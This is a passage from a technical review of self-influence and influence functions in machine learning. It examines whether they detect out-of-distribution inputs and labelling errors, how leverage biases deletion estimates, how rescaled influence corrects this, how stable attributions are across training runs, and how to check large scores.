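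Sharma and colleagues directly tested whether SCOD can detect wrong predictions, not just inputs from another data set. They used the runway network, which estimates an aircraft's position from a wing camera. They trained it on morning images and tested it on clear-weather images from the whole day, counting an input as out-of-distribution only if the network's error exceeded a threshold. SCOD separated large errors from small ones almost perfectly, about as well as the five separate networks did. This is the most direct evidence here that a score like self-influence can predict errors, but it comes from one network and a mild shift in lighting.

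### Successors since 2024

*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) keeps the idea behind SCOD but uses less memory, with usage growing only logarithmically with the number of parameters. Other successors depart further from self-influence.

Zhang and colleagues bound how far the final prediction could move if something disturbed the network during training. Their bound applies to networks that behave as if they were linear in their parameters, and it uses the distance from the test input's gradient to the nearest training gradient. TULiP estimates a related bound by adding random noise to the trained weights, so it needs neither the training data nor an inverse matrix. It then averages the predictions of several perturbed networks and uses the entropy of the average as its score.

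On four image benchmarks, TULiP's AUROC for subtle shifts was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points higher than that of the unperturbed network's entropy. It had the highest AUROC of the twelve detectors on three of the four benchmarks. For larger shifts it gained 0.5 to 2.6 points, but several other detectors did better. On ImageNet it reached 88.9 per cent, while a method that prunes and simplifies activations reached 95.7.

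Zhang and colleagues found that unusual images had only slightly longer gradients than familiar ImageNet images, although *CUPID* (2026) argues that a large output gradient signals an unfamiliar input. Subtracting a term that depends on how far the parameters had moved from their starting values raised the AUROC for large shifts by more than 15 points. The gradient's direction relative to what the network learned was evidently much more informative than its length.

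*SG-OIF* (Rao, Jiang and Xu, 2025) computes influence scores with an inverse curvature matrix, multiplies each score by a weight that falls to zero when the iterative solver is far from converging, and refines large scores that have low weights. A large score can therefore mean that the computation failed, which gives no information about the prediction. The method achieved an area under the precision–recall curve of 99.8 per cent for detecting unusual inputs to a digit classifier.

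Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the curvature of the loss on the test inputs themselves. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 6 times as large on somewhat unusual images as on familiar ones, and 17 times as large on very unusual ones. Their detector, FOLD, needs no training covariance. It partly normalizes the length of the last-layer features, then computes

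Σ pᵢ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖Σ pᵢwᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and wᵢ is the vector of weights for that class. This is the spread of the weight vectors across the classes that the network considers possible, and it is zero if one class has all the probability.

FOLD averaged an AUROC of 87.2 per cent on four benchmarks, and 87.9 when combined with ReAct, a method that limits extreme activations. The best of 13 earlier detectors averaged 86.3, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 72.5. When Park, Jung and colleagues chose the amount of normalization from familiar data alone, FOLD's average fell to 86.2, about the same as the best earlier methods. FOLD, one of the strongest recent detectors from this line of work, is a refined measure of the classifier's confidence, so it will still tend to give a low score when the network is confidently wrong.

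Success on these benchmarks is also weak evidence that a score predicts errors well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that the best measure of uncertainty depended on the purpose. Matching the measure to the loss used to judge the predictions worked best for deciding which predictions to withhold, while a different measure, based on the logarithmic loss, was the most reliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

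### Low self-influence is not a certificate of safety

Variance measures how much a prediction depends on chance in the data or the training run, so it does not include errors that occur in every run. Suppose the true labels in the four-point example include an extra term, x₁² − 1. Since x₁ is always 1 or −1 in the training data, the term is zero there, and a linear model fits perfectly. At (0, 0), the self-influence is zero and the model predicts 0, but the extra term makes the true value −1. At (2, 0), the self-influence is only twice the training average, but the prediction is wrong by 3.

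Self-influence also leaves out noise in the test input's own label. In linear regression, the difference between a new label and the prediction has variance σ²(1 + s), which is still about σ² when s is close to zero. If some kinds of input have much noisier labels than others, self-influence based on output gradients does not show the difference.

Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria proposed Resampling Uncertainty Estimation in 2019 to correct for this. It uses influence functions to estimate how much the prediction would vary if the training set were resampled. Dawid and colleagues explain that a prediction counts as reliable under this method only if there are similar training examples and the model fits them well. For squared loss, each training example's contribution is its influence score times its residual, so poorly fitted neighbours raise the estimate. But a large network can fit its training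 data almost exactly, which makes the residuals, and therefore the estimated variance, close to zero even for an input with very high self-influence.

Finally, feature collapse can give an unfamiliar input an ordinary self-influence. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of cats. None of the three labels is correct for a dog, so every prediction for a dog was wrong, yet the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

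## Does high self-influence mean the attribution is unreliable?

The answer depends on what "unreliable" means. Scores may change when an analyst adjusts the damping or alters a few training examples. They may differ between two networks trained on the same data. Or they may fail to predict the effect of deleting the high-scoring examples and retraining the model. An attribution can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a method that always returned the same ranking would be stable but wouldn't explain the model's predictions.

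A test input's self-influence matters mainly for the first test. By the bound on reweighting, it limits how far a score can move when the training data shift slightly, but it doesn't by itself make a ranking easier to overturn. The accuracy of the predicted effect of deleting a training example depends more on that example's leverage, and high leverage makes the usual estimate too small.

Scores can also fail the first test when the method inverts no matrix. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies models that generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Its score multiplies loss gradients and adds up the products over several checkpoints. During training, each image gets a randomly chosen noise level, and the length of its gradient depends heavily on that level. The researchers took 500 training images with scores close to zero and recomputed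 the scores at the noise level that gave the longest gradient. On average, the images rose 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000 because of gradient length, not leverage. Ordinary variation in noise level would change the rankings less, since the researchers deliberately chose the worst level.

### Deleting a high-leverage example

Linear regression without damping allows an exact comparison between predicted and actual deletions. Let A = ΦᵀΦ, and let h = φᵀA⁻¹φ be the leverage of a training example with features φ and label y. The fitted parameters satisfy Aθ̂ = Σφᵢyᵢ. Deleting the example takes φφᵀ away from A and φy away from the sum, so the new parameters θ′ satisfy

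(A − φφᵀ)θ′ = Aθ̂ − φy

Subtracting (A − φφᵀ)θ̂ from both sides leaves

(A − φφᵀ)(θ′ − θ̂) = rφ

where r = φᵀθ̂ − y is the residual. Since (A − φφᵀ)A⁻¹φ = φ − hφ = (1 − h)φ, the solution is

θ′ − θ̂ = rA⁻¹φ / (1 − h)

The influence function gives rA⁻¹φ, without the denominator, because it inverts the matrix from before the deletion. That matrix still includes the deleted example's contribution, which limits how far the parameters move.

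Plain influence therefore captures only a fraction 1 − h of the true effect, where h is the leverage. This fraction is 99 per cent at a leverage of 0.01, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 10 per cent at 0.9. For the dry beam in Hoaglin and Welsch's data, which has a leverage of about 0.6, it is about 40 per cent.

In the four-point data, every point has a leverage of 0.5. Suppose the point (1, 0.01) has label 1 and the others have label 0. The fitted parameters are then 0.25 and 25, so the model predicts 25 for the test input (0, 1). Removing (1, 0.01) leaves only zero labels, so every prediction becomes 0. The test prediction therefore falls by 25, but plain influence estimates a fall of 12.5. The prediction for (1, 0.01) itself falls by 0.5, and plain influence estimates a fall of 0.25. Both estimates are half the true value, although (0, 1) has 5,000 times the self-influence of (1, 0.01).

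So in linear regression, an unusual test input doesn't by itself increase the estimate's relative error. The estimate can still be less accurate than for other inputs, because the largest scores may come from rare training examples, which have high leverage. Suppose only one of 10,000 training examples has a component along some axis, with a value of 1 and a label of 1, and the model has weight decay with λ = 0.00001. The fitted parameter on that axis is 0.909. Deleting the example reduces it to zero, so the prediction for a test input one unit along the axis falls by 0.909. The influence score between the two inputs is about 9,100, but the influence function predicts a fall of only 0.083, because the model fits the rare label so closely that the residual is small.

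### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) builds a method on this correction. For each training example, the method estimates the effect of deleting it and taking one Newton step, which in linear and logistic regression means dividing the plain influence by 1 − h, where h is the leverage. To predict the effect of deleting a group, it adds up the corrected effects. In logistic regression, the leverage also includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so an example that the model classifies with near certainty has little leverage even if its features are unusual.

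TRAK leaves out this denominator. If all examples have similar leverage, dropping it multiplies every score by roughly the same number, so a rank correlation such as LDS doesn't change.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five two-class tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, fitting a mildly penalised logistic regression to fixed features. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training examples, either at random or in clusters, and refitted the model. They compared the predicted and actual changes in the test predictions, the test loss and the loss on the original training set. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, while the plain estimates were usually too small.

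The size of the gap depends on the number of features per example. Without the penalty, the average leverage would equal this ratio, which is 0.32 for the sound recordings (512 features, 1,600 examples) and 0.80 for the emails (3,294 features, 4,137 examples). An example with a leverage of 0.80 would have a true effect five times the plain estimate. The penalty lowers these leverages. Rubinstein and Hopkins also found that plain influence got worse as they shrank a large set of film reviews, and that it caught up with the rescaled version when they strengthened the penalty.

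Their result helps explain why earlier studies found that influence estimates were too small but correlated well with the true values. If every example needs a similar correction, the correction changes the scale of the estimates but preserves their order. In cat-versus-dog classification, however, different ways of choosing the deleted groups led to very different corrections, and uncorrected influence estimates ranked the groups in the wrong order.

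All of these experiments used logistic regression, and the rescaled estimates were visibly off for some sound recordings. Their theorem also assumes that deleted examples overlap little in feature space, which fails for a cluster of similar rare examples. This overlap can cause large errors. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, three of the 24 children returned. If a single parameter of a linear regression sets the prediction for these children, the model predicts their average label, 0.125. Deleting 20 children who did not return raises the prediction to 0.75, an increase of 0.625. Plain influence predicts an increase of only 0.104. Rescaling raises this estimate only to 0.109, because each child has a leverage of 1/24. The group has a leverage of 20/24, and dividing the plain estimate by 1 − 20/24 gives the correct answer. In this example, the theorem would cover the deletion of at most 11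 children.

### Strange features or a surprising label

Self-influence computed from loss gradients reflects the size of the model's error as well as how unusual the features are. With squared loss and a C computed from output gradients,

self-influence from loss gradients = r² φᵀC⁻¹φ

A training example with ordinary features (a feature self-influence of 2) and a residual of 1 has the same self-influence score, 2, as an example with a feature self-influence of 200 and a residual of 0.1.

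This matters for an experiment that Li and colleagues present as support for their theory. They gave 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. The AUROC for finding the wrong labels was 0.970, and the top 10,000 images in the ranking contained 94.1 per cent of them, or about 4,700. A random selection of 10,000 images would contain about 1,000.

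Li and colleagues explain the result by saying that mislabelled points lie in regions of feature space with few training examples. But they trained only the last layer, so changing an image's label doesn't change its activations. A score computed from the activations alone would have an expected AUROC of 0.5 for random label changes. The loss gradient, which their appendix uses as φ, does depend on the label. It is almost zero for a confident and correct prediction, but becomes large if the label is replaced with a wrong one that the model doesn't learn to reproduce. Li and colleagues report no comparison with the simplest alternative, ranking the images by their loss.

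Other evidence suggests that this task doesn't require the inverse matrix. *GEX* (Kim, Kim and Yang, 2023) reports results for an image network trained on handwritten digits with 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A self-influence score that only averages the squared lengths of randomly projected loss gradients over several checkpoints had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for one that uses the inverse of the Hessian's largest eigenvalues. Self-influence beat the loss in Koh and Liang's spam-filter experiment, which is evidence that features can add some signal, but most of the signal seems to come from the size of the error.

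High leverage can hide a wrong label. By the deletion formula, a training example's residual is (1 − h) times the error the model would make on it without having trained on it, where h is the example's leverage. If that error is held fixed, the loss-gradient score is proportional to h(1 − h)². The score peaks at a leverage of 1/3 and falls to about a sixteenth of the peak at 0.9, because the model has fitted the wrong label almost perfectly. Cook's distance (1977) removes this problem by dividing by (1 − h)².

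Real labelling errors are also harder to find than random ones. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, used a question-answering data set in which experts had checked 205 examples. When they shuffled 10 per cent of the labels, 94 per cent of the shuffled examples landed in the top 30 per cent by self-influence. None of the examples the experts had marked as mislabelled was in the top 20 per cent. A model may fit ambiguous or systematically mislabelled questions easily, which leaves a small residual and therefore a low score.

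None of this evidence covers unusual test inputs. The mislabelled images were ordinary images with surprising labels, whereas an unusual test input has strange features and no label. Using the model's own prediction as the label doesn't help, because confident predictions then get smaller scores. Li and colleagues call label-noise detection the "silver lining" of their OOD barrier, but the barrier concerns features and the detection mostly concerns errors.

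### Agreement between training runs

Before using self-influence to clean data, Bejan and colleagues checked whether it was stable across models. They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long texts, on the question-answering data and compared rankings of the training examples by self-influence. The table gives the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings and the rank correlation. The ranges cover scores from the first layers, the last layers and all layers.

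| Difference between the two models | Overlap of top tenths | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, data order and random seed | 78–88% | 0.78–0.93 |
| 220 million or 770 million parameters | 42–68% | 0.43–0.63 |
| Attention mechanism | 42–61% | 0.29–0.59 |

Self-influence was fairly stable across reruns but much less so across architectures. The last layers gave the most stable ranking in the first comparison and the least stable in the other two. Rank correlations between runs were also at least 0.73 for a translation model trained from scratch, so a shared pretrained starting point can't explain all of the stability.

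Scores between different examples may be much less stable than self-influence. Bejan and colleagues contrast their results with a 2021 study by Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard, in which such scores had an overlap of at most 33 per cent and a correlation below 0.07. The two studies used different data and models, but the four-point example shows one reason to expect a difference in stability. Moving a training example from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) reverses the sign of its score with (0, 1). The self-influence of (0, 1) stays at 10,000 if C is fixed, and it can't change sign because it is a sum of squares.

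Even the true effect of deleting an example varies between runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this effect in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* by retraining small networks on 150 images of three digits and on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each training image, they trained ten networks with it and ten without it, used five late checkpoints from each, and tested whether the average change in a test image's loss differed from zero. With a new random initialization for each run, the p-value averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, so for most pairs of images they could not distinguish the effect from noise. When the initialization was fixed and only the order of the data varied, the averages were 0.025 for the digits and 0.487 for CIFAR-10.

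These p-values probably understate the noise. The test assumes that all 2,500 differences between the 50 checkpoints trained with the image and the 50 trained without it are independent, but the checkpoints came from only 20 training runs.

Influence functions had p-values similar to those of retraining, 0.352 and 0.575. The cosine between two loss gradients, another attribution score, had lower p-values, 0.003 and 0.356, meaning it was much steadier. Nguyen, Seo and Oh regard this as a fault, because a score shouldn't be far more consistent than the effect it estimates. On the digits, no method's average scores correlated with the average effect of retraining. Some pairs of images did have consistent effects, and Nguyen et al. recommend attribution only for those pairs.

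Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more hopeful about the same noise, and describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". They argue that an attribution method should predict how deletion changes the whole distribution of trained models, and that removing one example from a large data set changes this distribution too little for a few retraining runs to reveal. In a small regression task, the deletion that most changed the average prediction was not the one that most changed the spread. Removing a neighbouring point barely moved the average but made the predictions much more variable. LDS compares averages, so it would miss such an effect.

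For an unusual input, the spread across runs may be more interesting, since different runs may agree only because of a few examples. Neither study sorted its test inputs by self-influence, so it is still an open question whether inflated scores agree less between runs.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

The best-known warning about this test predates these results. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a tiny network on measurements of iris flowers so they could compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the effects of retraining. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered the correlation.

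Basu and colleagues retrained from the trained parameters, so a new random initialization can't explain the drop. The result fits the small-eigenvalue explanation, since weight decay raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian during training, whereas damping added afterwards describes a different model from the one that was trained. But Basu and colleagues attribute part of the decline in deeper networks to the largest eigenvalue, which grew with depth and made the linear approximation worse. Self-influence gives little weight to directions with large eigenvalues, so it might not reveal this failure.

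Accuracy also varied considerably with the choice of test point and training examples. For a small digit classifier with weight decay, predictions were good for the highest-scoring training images and poor for those around the 30th percentile. This supports checking only the top of a ranking, but it doesn't establish that high scores are accurate for unusual inputs.

Influence functions can also fail as training gets longer. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* analyses two training runs that differ only by a small change in the weight of some examples. Even with the same initialization and data order, their parameters can drift apart until a first-order approximation no longer describes the difference. In tests on language and image models, influence functions' predictions became less accurate as training continued. The paper concludes that influence functions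 predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning, not of retraining in general.

Removing the small-eigenvalue directions doesn't restore accuracy. Kim and colleagues added ten points from one class to the middle of a ring of points from the other. When they retrained without each point in turn, these ten had the highest true self-influence. Self-influence scores from a heavily damped influence function separated the ten from the other 60 points with an AUROC of 0.995, but with only the 50 largest eigenvalues, the AUROC fell to 0.72. This agrees with the ASTRA experiments, in which low-curvature directions also helped predict the results of retraining.

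A literature search found no experiment that retrained models to check attribution scores for deliberately out-of-distribution inputs, though one may exist. Common benchmarks don't answer the question either. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, computes LDS on 1,000 images and 487 texts from the validation sets that accompany the training data.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) comes closest. It trains a fast attribution model on pairs of training images, then applies it to images that a diffusion model generated. The fast model's rankings correlated at 0.86 to 0.89 with those of the slower method it imitates, and it did nearly as well as that method in tests that involved retraining without the top-ranked images. But the distribution shift is mild, because a good diffusion model generates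 images much like its training data.

Bejan and colleagues retrained a translation model on only the tenth of a web-crawled corpus with the lowest self-influence, then tested it on news articles. Filtering raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 21.4 to 30.5. This is good evidence for filtering very noisy data, but it doesn't test whether the attribution scores for any particular news sentence were right.

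### How to check a large score

Start by comparing the test input's self-influence with the training examples', using output gradients for both. The raw training values are too low for a fair comparison, but the deletion formula corrects this. If someone left a training example with leverage h out of the matrix, its self-influence would be about

n · h / (1 − h)

With 500 features and 1,000 examples, the correction turns the typical leverage of 0.5 into a self-influence of 1,000, close to the average of 1,002 for new Gaussian inputs. It raises the dry beam's value from 6.0 to about 15, so the imaginary eleventh beam, at 13.7, is no more unusual than a beam already in the data. A test input above the 99th percentile of the corrected values is worth checking.

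The next check is to recompute the scores at several values of λ, such as the value implied by the length of training and values ten times larger and smaller. The sizes of the scores will change for any input with large components in poorly covered directions, so it is more useful to check whether the same examples stay at the top with the same signs. In the four-point data, the training example (1, −0.01) has a score of −49 for the test input (1, 1) at λ = 0.0001, but 0.81 at λ = 0.1. An analyst who looked at only one of these values would misjudge how firmly the data determine the sign.

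Splitting the scores by direction shows where such a reversal comes from. One workable rule is to call a direction well covered if its eigenvalue is at least 10λ, since damping then removes less than a tenth of its contribution. Directions with smaller positive eigenvalues form the small-eigenvalue part, and those outside the range of C are unseen. At λ = 0.0001, the first axis contributes 1 to the score of (1, 1) with (1, 0.01), and the second contributes 50.

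If most of the self-influence comes from well-covered directions, a high value is little reason to doubt the ranking. If most comes from small-eigenvalue directions, the influence scores need checking against those from another training run. If most comes from unseen directions, the influence scores describe only the familiar part of the input, and random projection may have added false scores. For large networks, computing every eigenvector takes too much computation. An analyst can compute only the leading ones, but the remainder will mix small-eigenvalue and unseen directions.

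The last step is to delete the top examples together and retrain, with random deletions of the same number of examples as a control. Deleting them one at a time is worse because it can miss their combined effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data, where the output is 1 if the training set includes at least one of the first two groups and at least one of the last two, and 0 otherwise. Deleting any single group leaves the output at 1, but deleting the first two together changes it to 0. Two near-duplicate rare examples can be redundant in the same way.

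LDS is a poor substitute for this check. If one rare example determines the prediction for an unusual input, the retrained models' outputs form two clusters, one for training subsets that contain the example and one for those that don't. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* corrects LDS for training noise, but its conversion to rank correlations assumes that predicted and actual outputs are jointly Gaussian, which isn't true when the outputs form two clusters.

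The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread between random seeds. With m runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/m) times that spread. An effect as large as the spread reaches two standard errors with eight runs per group, while one a tenth as large needs 800. If that takes too much compute, fine-tuning for a few steps with and without the top examples can at least test the short-term prediction.
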